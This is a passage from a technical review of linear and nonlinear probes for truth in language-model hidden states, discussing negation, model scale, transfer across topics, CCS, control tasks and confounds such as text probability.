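Besides the statements about cities and Spanish words, they used "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", where x and y are number words from fifty-one to ninety-nine. They excluded multiples of ten, leaving 45 numbers that form 1,980 ordered pairs. They also negated the statements about cities and Spanish words, and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". Finally, they borrowed three messier datasets from other researchers: one about companies, one of common claims, and one from CounterFact.

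They first used principal component analysis to plot the hidden states along the two perpendicular directions that capture the most variation. In the 7B model, the number statements clustered by wording, such as whether they contained "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false statements separated clearly, but the direction towards true "larger than" statements was also the direction towards false "smaller than" statements. In the 70B model, true and false statements of both kinds separated along a common direction.

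The 13B model showed a similar sequence across its layers. In early layers, the direction that separated true from false statements about cities was opposite to the one for their negations. By layer 12, the two directions were roughly at right angles, and in later layers they lined up.

Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models represent more general abstractions, and that later layers within a model may too. On this view, small models represent surface features, larger ones represent something like "close association" (as between Beijing and China), and the largest represent truth.

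Their transfer tests support the same conclusion. They trained probes on statements about cities, on those statements plus their negations, on one or both kinds of number comparison, or on nonfactual text, and tested each probe on every true–false dataset. Probes transferred better in the larger models. In the 13B and 70B models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison correctly classified over 95% of the statements about Spanish words, whether they were fitted with logistic regression, difference of means or CCS. This is impressive because "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four" and "the Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'" have little in common apart from having a truth value.

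Principal component analysis shows which differences are largest, so its plots can support the claim that truth is not *prominent* in a smaller model, but not the claim that truth is missing. In the plot for the 13B model, the two kinds of number comparison separate in opposite directions, yet a probe trained on both finds a direction that works even for Spanish. The plot doesn't show this general direction because another is more prominent. The clusters in the 7B model may hide a general direction too.

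### A feature that changes sign

Marks and Tegmark explain the opposite directions with two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, while the other correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. An example of the second kind is how closely a statement's two terms are associated. This feature is high in both "Beijing is in China", which is true, and "Beijing is not in China", which is false.

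We can write this down. Let $t$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $s$ be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from everything else it contains, the hidden state is then

$$h = a\,t\,u + b\,s\,t\,w$$

where $u$ and $w$ are directions at right angles to each other, and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the consistent and the reversing feature. The truth direction is $au + bw$ for affirmative statements and $au - bw$ for negated ones, and the cosine of the angle between them is

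$$\frac{a^2 - b^2}{a^2 + b^2}$$

If the reversing feature dominates, the cosine is near −1 and the directions are opposite. If the features are equally strong, the directions are at right angles. If the consistent feature dominates, the directions coincide. If $a$ grew steadily relative to $b$ through the layers of the 13B model, we would see the three stages that appear there.

With $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$, the four kinds of statement have these states:

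| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | (1, 1.5) | (−1, −1.5) |
| Negated | (1, −1.5) | (−1, 1.5) |

A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements has the direction (2, 3). It gives the negated true statement a score of 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 and the negated false one a score of 2.5, so it ranks the false statement above the true one in every negated pair. A probe trained on negated statements has the direction (2, −3). The sum of the two directions is (4, 0), which ranks both affirmative and negated pairs correctly.

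This is why Marks and Tegmark expected training on statements together with their opposites to help, and it did for both cities and number comparisons. For cities, most of the gain came from negated statements about Spanish words, so the probe may only have learned to handle "not". The number comparisons contain no "not", so the gain there is better evidence for the explanation.

Under this formula, a probe trained only on affirmative statements ranks negated ones correctly on average if the consistent feature is stronger than the reversing one ($a > b$), and wrongly if it is weaker ($a < b$). A slight change in their relative strength can therefore change whether a model passes the test, so a gradual shift with scale could look like the sudden emergence of a new ability.

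### Counting the topics that pass

Bao and colleagues ran this test on more models. For each of six topics (animals, cities, chemical symbols, scientific facts, inventors and Spanish words), they trained four types of probe on affirmative statements and tested them on the negated versions of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

| Model | Successful topics out of 6 |
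|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 |

The instruction-tuned Llama versions had the same counts as the base versions, except for the 70B model. Bao and colleagues conclude that consistent truth directions emerge only in capable models. They also think Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes, since the choice of probe made almost no difference in the more capable models.

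"Capable" describes the trend better than "large". Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B are nearly the same size, but one succeeded on four topics and the other on none. Llama-3.1-8B did as well as a model with 13 billion parameters. The differences between these models therefore don't come mainly from the number of parameters. None of them is small by the definition used here, so applying the trend to models with 1 or 2 billion parameters means extrapolating well below the smallest model tested, based on size, which doesn't explain the existing results.

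The count also doesn't show how far each score is from 0.5. A direction unrelated to truth would score above 0.5 on about half the topics. If the topics were independent, it would succeed on four or more of the six about a third of the time, so a count of four means little without the scores. It would fail on all six only once in 64 times. Llama-2-7B's failure on all six therefore looks more like a direction that reliably points the wrong way than like missing information.

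Some independent evidence suggests that Llama-2-7B represents truth less clearly. Bao and colleagues used a variance ratio to choose which layer to probe. In Llama-2-7B, the ratio had a clear peak only for Spanish words, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B the same layer was best across topics. However, they probed each model at only one layer, near the middle or just before it, and Marks and Tegmark found that the directions in the 13B model lined up only in later layers.

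Compound statements gave better results. Bao and colleagues trained probes on single statements, both affirmative and negated, and tested them on pairs joined with "and" or "or". With Llama-3.1-8B, all four types of probe succeeded on every topic. They did notably better on "and" than on "or" for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words.

This doesn't have to mean that the model computes whether the whole sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark built their compound statements so that half of them are true. For "and", each part is true with probability $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, independently of the other. Suppose a probe responds only to the second part, which is nearest to the token it reads. It gives a high score to every true compound, but also to the 41% of false compounds whose second part is true. These false compounds tie with the true ones, and a tie counts as half, so the AUROC is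 about 0.79. The figure for "or" is the same. If Bao and colleagues' compounds were built similarly, a probe could pass comfortably without any representation of "and" or "or".

The same probes also transferred from statements to questions. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions 20 times each, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. A linear probe trained on plain statements, and never on questions, classified 80.3% of the answers as true, and 64.1% of those were correct. It classified about a third of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones as false, so it is still far too unreliable to use as a lie detector.

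### A reversed sign in a model with 1.5 billion parameters

Vicidomini ran the only polarity test on a small model, putting each fact into four forms. For the Sun, these could be "The Sun is a star", "The Sun is a planet", "The Sun is not a planet" and "The Sun is not a star". Vicidomini used the average states of Qwen2.5-1.5B to compute one truth direction for affirmative statements, $t_A$, and another for negated statements, $t_N$, then tested both on facts left out of the calculation.

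| Direction | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative ($t_A$) | Affirmative | 0.981 |
| Affirmative ($t_A$) | Negated | 0.079 |
| General ($t_A + t_N$) | Negated | 0.954 |

The affirmative direction scores 0.079 on negated statements, which is far below chance, and reversing its sign would raise the score to 0.921. A probe without any information about the negated statements could not be wrong so consistently, so the hidden state contains the information and the probe has the wrong sign for it. The direction fails on negated statements by the standard of Bao and colleagues, but this failure doesn't show that a model of this size has no consistent representation of truth.

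Vicidomini designed the test around an account by Bürger and colleagues. As Vicidomini describes it, truth in language models occupies a two-dimensional space instead of a single direction. One dimension is the general truth direction, proportional to $t_A + t_N$, which separates true statements from false ones whether or not they contain "not". The other is a polarity direction, proportional to $t_A - t_N$, along which true and false statements swap sides when the sentence is negated. These are the consistent and reversing features in the formula above. Both dimensions separate true and false affirmative statements in the same way, so a probe trained only on affirmative statements uses both.

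The cosine between $t_A$ and $t_N$ in Qwen2.5-1.5B was −0.415 at layer 14 of 28. If the two features are at right angles, the reversing feature is about 1.6 times as strong as the consistent one, close to the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 1.5$. Marks and Tegmark saw the directions in the 13B model go from opposite to perpendicular to aligned, and this cosine falls between the first two stages. So the small model resembles an early stage of the larger one and has some of the general direction.

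The affirmative direction may detect only whether two words go together. "Sun" and "star" also go together in "The Sun is not a star", so a detector of word association would be right about affirmative statements and wrong about negated ones, just like this direction. This objection applies to every score from affirmative statements alone, including those of all 14 models in the comparison by size. The scores could be high even if the models represented only which words go together.

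The existence of a general truth direction is evidence that the hidden state contains more than two separate features, one for whether a statement's terms are associated and one for whether the statement is negated. With only those features, true statements would be the ones that are associated and affirmative or unassociated and negated, and no weighted sum of the two features can separate these from false statements. The truth directions for affirmative and negated statements, $t_A$ and $t_N$, would be nearly opposite and would mostly cancel when added. A single linear direction can work for both polarities only if the model has already combined the two features.

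So the score of 0.954 is better evidence for truth in a small model than the higher score of 0.981. However, Vicidomini's results give the general direction's score only on negated facts, not on affirmative ones. If $t_N$ were much longer than $t_A$, their sum, the general direction, would lean towards $t_N$ and could score well on negated facts for that reason alone. If the two are about equally long, the general direction separates both kinds of statement by the same average distance, and the argument holds. Adding the missing score would take minutes. The result also comes from one model and probably from easy facts, since the affirmative score is much higher than the same model's single-direction score of 0.792 on CounterFact.

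Methods that don't use labels can find polarity instead of truth. Vicidomini applied the single-direction method, which finds the direction along which the sentences in each pair differ most, to a mixture of affirmative and negated pairs. The resulting direction had a cosine of 0.959 with the polarity direction and only 0.157 with the general one. The method finds the stronger feature, which in this model is the one that reverses under negation. Vicidomini presents this as a success because the method recovers polarity without polarity labels, but it is a warning, similar to the failure of CCS, for anyone looking for truth.

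### From topic to topic in small models

Real text varies in topic as well as negation, and a truth direction computed from statements about capitals may not work on statements about native languages. Vicidomini divided CounterFact into 33 kinds of fact, such as a person's citizenship or a product's manufacturer, and computed a separate truth direction for each kind in all 14 small models.

We can test whether these directions agree by multiplying the three pairwise cosines between the directions for any three kinds of fact. If the product is negative, at least two of the directions conflict, however their signs are chosen. If the cosines had random signs, half of all triples would contain such a conflict. The share was 19% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 13.5% in Llama-3.2-1B, 5% in Gemma-2-2B and 1.7% in the instruction-tuned Gemma. It was highest, at 30.5%, in OLMo-2-1B, the model with the unexplained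 low scores.

Truth directions for different kinds of fact are largely compatible even in models with 1 or 2 billion parameters. Agreement does not improve steadily with size in this range. Qwen2.5-3B has more conflicts than Qwen2.5-1.5B (26.7% against 19%), and the two Llama models have about the same share. Some of the conflicts are probably noise. When a model knows few facts of one kind, 60 pairs give a poor estimate of the direction, and its cosines with other directions can be positive or negative.

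Compatible directions still differ, and a single direction can perform worse on mixed data as a result. When Vicidomini mixed CounterFact with TruthfulQA, the score of the single direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 0.792 to 0.638, while the full linear probe's score barely changed. The full probe's high score on mixed data is weaker evidence for one general truth direction than it seems, because the probe learned from examples of both kinds and can combine several directions to fit them.

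### Training on many tasks

If narrow training data leads a probe to a feature that only happens to agree with truth, broader data should help. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* with 49 datasets from 17 types of task, including trivia questions, summaries and story endings. They held out eight datasets from three types of task for testing.

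In the 7-billion-parameter chat version of LLaMA-2, a logistic regression probe trained only on TruthfulQA classified 82% of new TruthfulQA answers correctly, but only 54% of the answers in eight other datasets. The difference-of-means probe scored 77% and 51%. When trained instead on the 41 remaining datasets, the two probes reached 69% and 70% on the same eight datasets, although their training data included no tasks of those types.

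The variety of the data mattered much more than the amount. Ten examples from each dataset worked about as well as 800, while adding more types of task generally improved accuracy. This fits the account with two features, because a few examples of another kind of statement can reveal that a feature reverses there, which more examples of the original kind can't.

The difference-of-means probe reached 73.9% with the 13B version of LLaMA-2-chat and 77.1% with Mistral-7B. Liu and colleagues describe this as a trend towards clearer truth directions in more advanced models. As in the negation tests, Mistral-7B does better than its size would suggest.

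Some of this accuracy may come from recognising a machine's writing style rather than truth, because for datasets that came with only a correct answer, Liu and colleagues mostly had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write a convincing wrong one. When logistic regression was also trained on examples from the test datasets, its accuracy rose from 64% to 90% on one set of news summaries and from 81% to 96% on another, but only from 71% to 75% on trivia questions. The large gains suggest that the summary datasets contain their own clues to which summaries are correct. The probes behind the 70% figure were not trained on the test datasets, so they could have learned those clues only if the training datasets share them.

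Every model in the study has at least 7 billion parameters. Since ten examples per dataset are enough, repeating the study on a model such as Llama-3.2-1B would take little effort. That would test general truth directions in small models far better than another score on CounterFact.

### Directions that flip during a conversation

Even a direction that transfers across topics and negation can change its meaning as a text goes on. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, mainly using the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They trained a logistic regression probe on yes-or-no questions about basic facts, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", using the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the false answer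 from its score for the true one, then added up the differences. A negative total means that the direction has reversed.

A user told the model that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of every real answer, then gave two examples. By the end of the conversation, false answers to new questions scored higher on the "factual" direction than true ones. The probe may have been detecting the answer the model was expected to give, which is normally the true one.

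Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day questions with their factual labels to the training data, much as researchers add negated statements to find a general truth direction. They then replayed two existing conversations, one about whether a language model is conscious and one in which a model talks about chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new direction stayed roughly stable for general science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic. The same happened when Gemma wrote its own side of the discussion about consciousness, so replaying another model's words was not the cause. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

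The true answer to "Do you experience qualia?" is debatable, which is partly why Lampinen and colleagues included the more extreme chakra conversation. They suggest that the model takes on a role implied by the conversation and that its representations change with the role. If so, the direction tracks what is true for the character, even where that differs from the facts.

A model can reverse its representations in this way only if it follows the conversation well enough to take up the role. If a small model's truth direction stayed the same through the same conversation, the model might represent the facts more firmly, or it might just have followed the conversation less well. To tell which, a researcher would have to check whether the model's answers had changed as well.

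## Does a nonlinear probe find truth that a linear probe misses?

A linear probe may score low because the hidden state lacks information about truth, or because it holds that information in a form that no weighted sum of its coordinates can recover. A nonlinear probe can test for the second case, but in practice it changes the score little. When the score does rise, the probe may have computed part of the answer itself rather than extracting it from the hidden state.

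### One direction against a full linear probe

The least flexible method researchers have tried on small models uses only the direction along which the two sentences of a minimal pair differ most. At layer 16 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini compared this method with a full linear probe and with a probe that uses two coordinates, one along that direction and one along the direction with the second-largest difference.

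| Statements | Pairs | Single direction | Two directions | Full linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact | 250 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact and TruthfulQA mixed | 250 | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

The full linear probe beats the single direction by 0.051, 0.062 and 0.203. Both methods score each hidden state with one weighted sum, $w \cdot h$, and differ only in how they choose the direction $w$. The gap therefore shows that the direction along which pairs differ most is not the one that best separates true from false. It can't show that truth needs more than one dimension, although Vicidomini treats it as a measure of how many dimensions truth takes up and links it to how much the model knows.

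One reason for the gap is that the method can learn a direction that also responds strongly to topic. Subtracting the false sentence's hidden state from the true one's removes whatever the two share, including topic, so training doesn't penalize such a direction. At test time the method scores statements one by one, and a true statement about hockey may score below a false one about Belgium. Logistic regression trains on whole hidden states, so it can adjust its direction to reduce the effect of topic.

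Mixing datasets adds a second problem. Suppose that the CounterFact pairs all differ by (3, 0) and an equal number of TruthfulQA pairs differ by (0, 2). The single-direction method looks for the unit vector $(v_1, v_2)$ that maximises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(9v_1^2 + 4v_2^2\right)$$

and the answer is (1, 0). The larger difference wins outright, and the chosen direction does no better than chance on TruthfulQA. A compromise such as (3, 2) would rank every pair correctly in both datasets, and a full linear probe is free to find it.

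Vicidomini found something similar after pooling eight kinds of fact in a Qwen model, using sentences without a full stop. The pooled direction had a cosine of 0.99 with the direction for facts about which continent a place is in. That continent direction has a negative cosine with the directions for facts about languages.

A separate direction for each of the two datasets can't fully explain the loss. If it did, adding the second-strongest direction should recover most of the 0.203, but it recovers only 0.013. There may be more than two directions, since CounterFact alone covers dozens of kinds of fact, or interference from topic may matter more. A difference-of-means probe on the same mixture would help to decide between these explanations, because it averages the datasets' directions but does not correct for topic.

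Across Vicidomini's 14 small models, the gap between the full probe's score and the single direction's score on CounterFact ranges from 0.007 to 0.150. This gap can change a lot while the linearly readable information stays the same. In Gemma-2-2B, instruction tuning raised the single direction's score from 0.777 to 0.876 but left the full probe's almost unchanged (0.875 before and 0.883 after). The gap also depends on which token's hidden state the researcher reads. In six models, it averaged 0.094 at the full stop and only 0.016 at the last word. According to Vicidomini, the differing word contributes one strong direction of its own at that position.

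Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad reject the single direction for another reason, its lack of a place for "neither" statements. They train three linear probes (true against the rest, false against the rest, neither against the rest) and turn the three scores into probabilities. They conclude that truth and falsehood are not mirror images of each other in the hidden states. For a task with only two labels this makes less difference than it seems. If $z_T$ and $z_F$ are the scores for true and false, the combined probability is

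$$\frac{e^{z_T}}{e^{z_T} + e^{z_F}} = \sigma(z_T - z_F)$$

The difference of two weighted sums is another weighted sum, so the decision depends on only one direction. The extra directions help only when "neither" is a possible answer.

### Adding a hidden layer

A ReLU network with two hidden units can reproduce any linear probe, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-w \cdot h) = w \cdot h$. With enough data and good training, a nonlinear probe of this kind should therefore never score lower than a linear one. A lower score is evidence of a problem in fitting the probe, not of a property of the hidden states.

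In the most controlled comparison, Haller and colleagues replaced Azaria and Mitchell's three-layer network with a single linear layer and kept the data splits, candidate layers and training settings the same. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, both probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original True-False statements and lost accuracy at about the same rate when the wording changed. However, because the linear probe already scored so high on the original statements, the nonlinear probe had almost no room to do better there.

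Bao and colleagues also compared logistic regression, the difference-of-means probe, Azaria and Mitchell's network, and a linear support vector machine, which places its boundary where the margin between the two groups is widest. All four reached the maximum score of 1.0 on statements about animals with Llama-3.1-8B, so that test could not rank them. On exam and trivia questions, which none of the probes had trained on, the support vector machine had the best accuracy, and its probabilities matched the actual share of correct answers most closely.

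Harder material leaves more room for a difference. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness* tested probes on medical questions worded in four styles. Averaged over four models, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units did slightly better than logistic regression in every style, according to *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026):

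| Style | Linear | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0.780 | 0.807 |
| Patient | 0.755 | 0.766 |
| Clinical note | 0.704 | 0.743 |
| Colloquial | 0.723 | 0.738 |

The paper concludes that a linear direction captures the signal well, since the two probes' confidence intervals overlapped in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style. But intervals can overlap even when one probe is reliably better, because both probes score the same statements and much of the sampling error cancels in the difference. A small real advantage for the nonlinear probe seems more likely than none.

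Other results are less favourable to nonlinear probes. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) used probes to detect hallucinated answers in English, Hindi and Hinglish, which mixes the two. In 18 comparisons across three models, the nonlinear probe scored higher than the linear probe ten times and lower eight times. It scored higher in all six English comparisons, by 0.011 on average. Its largest gain was 0.030. Its largest loss was 0.194, for Mistral on Hinglish, where the linear probe scored 0.893 and the nonlinear probe 0.699. A nonlinear probe can copy a linear one, so that loss must come from poor training or overfitting. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared both kinds of probe across the layers of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on four datasets, and found nearly identical curves in all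 12 cases.

There is much less evidence from models under 4 billion parameters. Haller and colleagues trained both probes on Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, but their tables for these models give only how fast the scores fall with rewording, not the scores themselves. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini tested the angle of a hidden state in the plane of the two strongest directions as a very restricted nonlinear score. It did worse than the single direction on common facts (0.928) and CounterFact (0.771). It did better on the mixed datasets (0.676 against 0.638), but that gain is small enough to be chance. Vicidomini has since retracted the claim that this angle encodes truth.

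The close match between linear and nonlinear probes in larger models may not extend to small ones. Bao and colleagues ranked models by capability and found that differences between probes became negligible only from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards, so a difference is most likely in weaker models. Training both kinds of probe on Vicidomini's 14 models would take little compute, but fitting a network with hundreds of thousands of weights would require far more than 250 pairs.

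### What a flexible probe can work out for itself

If such a test favoured the nonlinear probe, the result would be hard to interpret. We can see this from the earlier negation example, in which a model stores only whether a statement's terms go together ($a$, 1 or −1) and whether the statement is affirmative ($s$, 1 or −1). The statement is true exactly when $a = s$.

| Statement | $a$ | $s$ | True? |
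|---|---|---|---|
| The Sun is a star | 1 | 1 | yes |
| The Sun is a planet | −1 | 1 | no |
| The Sun is not a star | 1 | −1 | no |
| The Sun is not a planet | −1 | −1 | yes |

Every linear probe has an AUROC of 0.5 on these four states. A network with two hidden units gets them all right, because

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a+s) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-a-s)$$

is 2 for the true statements and 0 for the false ones. Yet this model never computed whether anything was true. It kept two ingredients, and the probe combined them. A model that really did represent truth, but in a curved form, could produce the same pair of scores.

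Information theory makes the point general. Let $Y$ be the truth label, $S$ the sentence and $h$ the hidden state, and let $I(Y;S)$ be the mutual information between label and sentence, the number of bits that the sentence provides about the label. We can split the information that $S$ and $h$ jointly provide in two ways:

$$I(Y; S, h) = I(Y;S) + I(Y;h \mid S) = I(Y;h) + I(Y;S \mid h)$$

The model computes $h$ from $S$ alone, so for anyone who already has the sentence, $h$ adds nothing and $I(Y;h \mid S) = 0$. Rearranging gives

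$$I(Y;h) = I(Y;S) - I(Y;S \mid h) \leq I(Y;S)$$

This is the data-processing inequality, which means that processing a sentence cannot add information about its truth. For clear factual statements, half of them true, the wording determines the label, so $I(Y;S)$ is one bit. If the sentence can be recovered from the hidden state, the subtracted term is zero and the hidden state also carries one bit. This holds even for a tiny model that has learned no facts, provided its hidden states preserve the sentence. If a probe of unlimited power succeeded, it would therefore show only that the hidden state preserves the wording.

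Real probes are trained on only a few hundred or a few thousand statements. A probe trained on statements about other cities can't learn from them that Bissau is in Guinea-Bissau. To classify held-out statements of isolated facts like this correctly, the probe has to use information encoded in the model. The risk that the probe works out the answer itself is greater when the labels follow a rule. After enough examples like "sixty-one is larger than fifty-four", a flexible probe could learn to compare the two numbers.

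### Measuring the probe's share of the work

Researchers who probe for grammar met this problem before those who probe for truth. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, which give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears. "Dog" might always be labelled a verb and "run" a preposition. Nothing in the language model's training teaches these labels, so a probe can predict them only by learning which label goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Linear and nonlinear probes did about equally well on real parts of speech, but the nonlinear probes did much better on the random labels and were therefore less selective.

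A control task for truth might give each country a random label, train a probe on some cities and test it on others. If a linear probe scored 95% on truth and 60% on the random labels, its selectivity would be the difference, 35 points. If a nonlinear probe scored 96% and 90%, its selectivity would be 6 points, so its truth score would be less informative despite being slightly higher.

This control measures how well a probe memorises words, but a probe can also succeed without the model's help and without memorising any words, as the network that combined $a$ and $s$ did. Detecting this would require a control task that rewards combining two features that the model has no reason to combine, such as whether a sentence is negated and whether it mentions a city in Asia.

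Vicidomini's shuffled-label test estimates the effect of picking the best layer. It does not measure how much a stronger probe could memorise, because memorising the shuffled training labels does not help on held-out pairs.

Elena Voita and Ivan Titov suggested in 2020 that researchers measure description length instead of accuracy. Suppose that one person has the hidden states and their labels, and must send the labels to someone who has only the hidden states. Without a probe, a balanced set of true and false labels costs one bit per label. A good probe makes the labels predictable and the message shorter. In the "online" version of the method, the sender transmits a first block of labels at full price, both sides train a probe on it, and the sender uses that probe's probabilities to encode the next block. They then retrain on everything sent so far and continue. With $t_1$ labels in the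 first block, the total cost in bits is

$$L = t_1 - \sum_{i > t_1} \log_2 p_i(y_i \mid h_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probe trained on the blocks before the one that contains statement $i$.

Suppose there are 1,000 labels and the first block of 100 takes 100 bits. If the probe then gives every correct label a probability of 0.9, the other 900 take 137 bits, for a total of 237. If it needs 500 labels to get that good, and gives correct labels a probability of only 0.6 until then, the total is 471 bits. Both probes end up equally accurate, but truth was easier for the first to learn. This measure lets researchers use a neural network without deciding beforehand how large it may be, because a network that needs many examples to learn the task gets a higher total. For small models, it would also show whether a probe with a modest final score had picked up a signal quickly.

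Tiago Pimentel and colleagues gave the opposite advice in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. If the aim is to estimate how much information a hidden state contains, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can find. The reason is that any probe $p$ gives a lower bound,

$$I(Y;h) \geq H(Y) - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 p(Y \mid h)\right]$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before anyone looks at the hidden state. A weak probe gives a loose bound, and deliberately restricting the probe only makes the estimate worse.

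This reasoning is correct about the amount of information in a representation. For factual statements, though, that amount is one bit for nearly any model that preserves its input, by the data-processing argument, so it can't be used to compare models. Models do differ in how easily a simple probe can extract the information, which makes linear scores and description lengths worth measuring. A nonlinear score is still useful for checking a linear probe's negative result. If a well-trained network also fails, it is much less likely that truth is present in a curved form.

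### Replacing the model's weights

Giving a language model random parameters removes everything it learned, which is another way to see what the probe contributes. Bao and colleagues did this with Llama-3.1-8B, and the four probes got the following scores on statements about animals.

| Probe | Random weights | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Neural network | 0.52 | 1.0 |
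| Difference of means | 0.58 | 1.0 |
| Support vector machine | 0.50 | 1.0 |

This rules out the simplest concern, that the probes learned to classify these statements from the wording alone and would have succeeded on any network whose activations preserved it. The neural network probe was flexible enough to learn such a classification, but it failed to do so with the amount of data available. The score of 0.58 comes from the least flexible of the four probes, so it probably reflects noise or a trace of wording rather than the probe having learned the task.

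Bao and colleagues infer that training produces the truth direction, which goes a little further than the control allows. Training also gives the model many features that help predict whether a statement is true but don't represent truth itself, such as which words go together and which animals are mammals. Random weights remove these features too, so a probe that relied on them would also fail the control. The test also covers only one dataset and one model, and that model is not small. Repeating it on a model with 1 billion parameters, with negated statements included, would show how far the result holds for small models.

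### CCS and the score of a random direction

Contrast-consistent search may not avoid the problem, even though it is trained without truth labels and so has none to memorise. The fitted probe counts a statement $x^+$ as true if its output is larger for $x^+$ than for the negation $x^-$. For a linear probe with weights $w$, this condition is $w \cdot (h^+ - h^-) > 0$, where $h^+$ and $h^-$ are the hidden states for $x^+$ and $x^-$.

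Fabien Roger tested how much of CCS's accuracy comes from training by comparing trained CCS probes with linear probes that had random weights. The random probes scored well above 50% on question-answering datasets. The trained probes did better, but their lead over the random probes was much smaller than their lead over chance.

Part of this arises because the researcher chooses each probe's sign after scoring it, flipping any probe that scores below 50%. On a test of 100 statements, flipping alone raises the average score of pure guessing from 50% to about 54%.

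The subtraction $h^+ - h^-$ matters more. It removes the topic and the shared wording, and CCS also standardises the two groups to remove the effect of the word "not". What is left may consist largely of truth. Let $\delta$ be the vector between the average difference for pairs in which $x^+$ is true and the average for pairs in which it is false, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each group. Along a random unit vector in $d$ dimensions, the squared distance between the groups averages $\|\delta\|^2/d$ and the variance within them averages $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)/d$. The ratio of the two is

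$$\frac{\|\delta\|^2}{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}$$

and the number of dimensions cancels out. If the ratio is 1 and the remaining variation is roughly normal and spread over many directions, random probes average about 65% accuracy once the researcher has picked the sign. If the ratio is 4, they average 75%. A random probe does well when truth makes up a large share of what differs between a statement and its negation. Its success is therefore some evidence about the hidden states, but none at all that CCS has found a special direction.

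Roger also ran CCS repeatedly, each time requiring the new direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. After 20 rounds, accuracy had fallen only slightly. Probes at right angles to each other can all work even when true and false statements differ along a single line, so this result does not show that truth occupies at least 20 dimensions. For example, if true statements lie around (1, 1) and false ones around (−1, −1), each coordinate alone is a good probe. When Roger removed the difference-of-means direction from the hidden states, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised linear probes dropped to about chance, which is consistent with a difference along a single line.

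## When does a probe's score mislead about what the model encodes?

A linear probe has little capacity to work out answers itself, but its score can still misrepresent what the model encodes. The score can be too high if true and false statements differ in something besides truth, or if the researcher reports the best of many attempts. It can be too low if the researcher probes the wrong hidden state or uses statements that the model handles badly. Low scores need particular care in small models, because researchers can easily blame the model's size for a problem with the method.

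### Probable text

A truth probe may respond only to how probable a sentence is. In Marks and Tegmark's data, truth and log probability have a correlation of 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations. The correlations are stronger for statements about Spanish words (0.95) and their negations (−0.89).

From these figures we can estimate how well probability alone would do, without any probe. Suppose the log probabilities of true and false statements follow normal distributions with equal spread. In a balanced dataset, a correlation of $r$ then puts the two averages $d$ standard deviations apart, where

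$$d = \frac{2r}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}, \qquad \text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A correlation of 0.85 gives an AUROC of about 0.99, and −0.63 gives about 0.13. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Vicidomini's affirmative direction scored 0.981 on affirmative facts and 0.079 on negated ones, which is much what a detector of probable text would score. The models and facts differ, so the match doesn't prove that the direction detects probability. But a score near 1 on affirmative statements clearly can't rule it out.

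To check this explanation, Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on 10,000 nonfactual texts, each ending with either the token LLaMA-13B ranked most likely or the one it ranked 100th. The probe was accurate on the Spanish statements but fell below chance where probable statements tend to be false.

The test can distinguish truth from likely text only because it includes negated statements. On affirmative Spanish sentences alone, a probe for likely text would have appeared to generalize to truth.

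Tests of whether a model uses a direction can also fail to separate truth from probability. Marks and Tegmark shifted false Spanish statements in the 13B model along the difference-of-means direction from likely text, which closed 0.70 of the gap to true statements. Shifting along the direction from statements about cities closed 0.77. They suggest that the direction from likely text may work because truth and probability nearly coincide in the Spanish data. If so, we can't tell from this intervention which of the two the model uses, and testing it on negated statements would be more informative.

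All of these models have at least 7 billion parameters, but the check would take little compute on a small one. A researcher can score each statement by its log probability and compare the resulting AUROC with the probe's, separately for affirmative and negated statements.

### The answer word

A probe can predict whether a sentence is true from the identity of the word that makes it true or false, so Vicidomini reads the hidden state at a closing full stop instead. At layer 0, the full stop has the same state in every sentence, so the probe gives every statement the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5.

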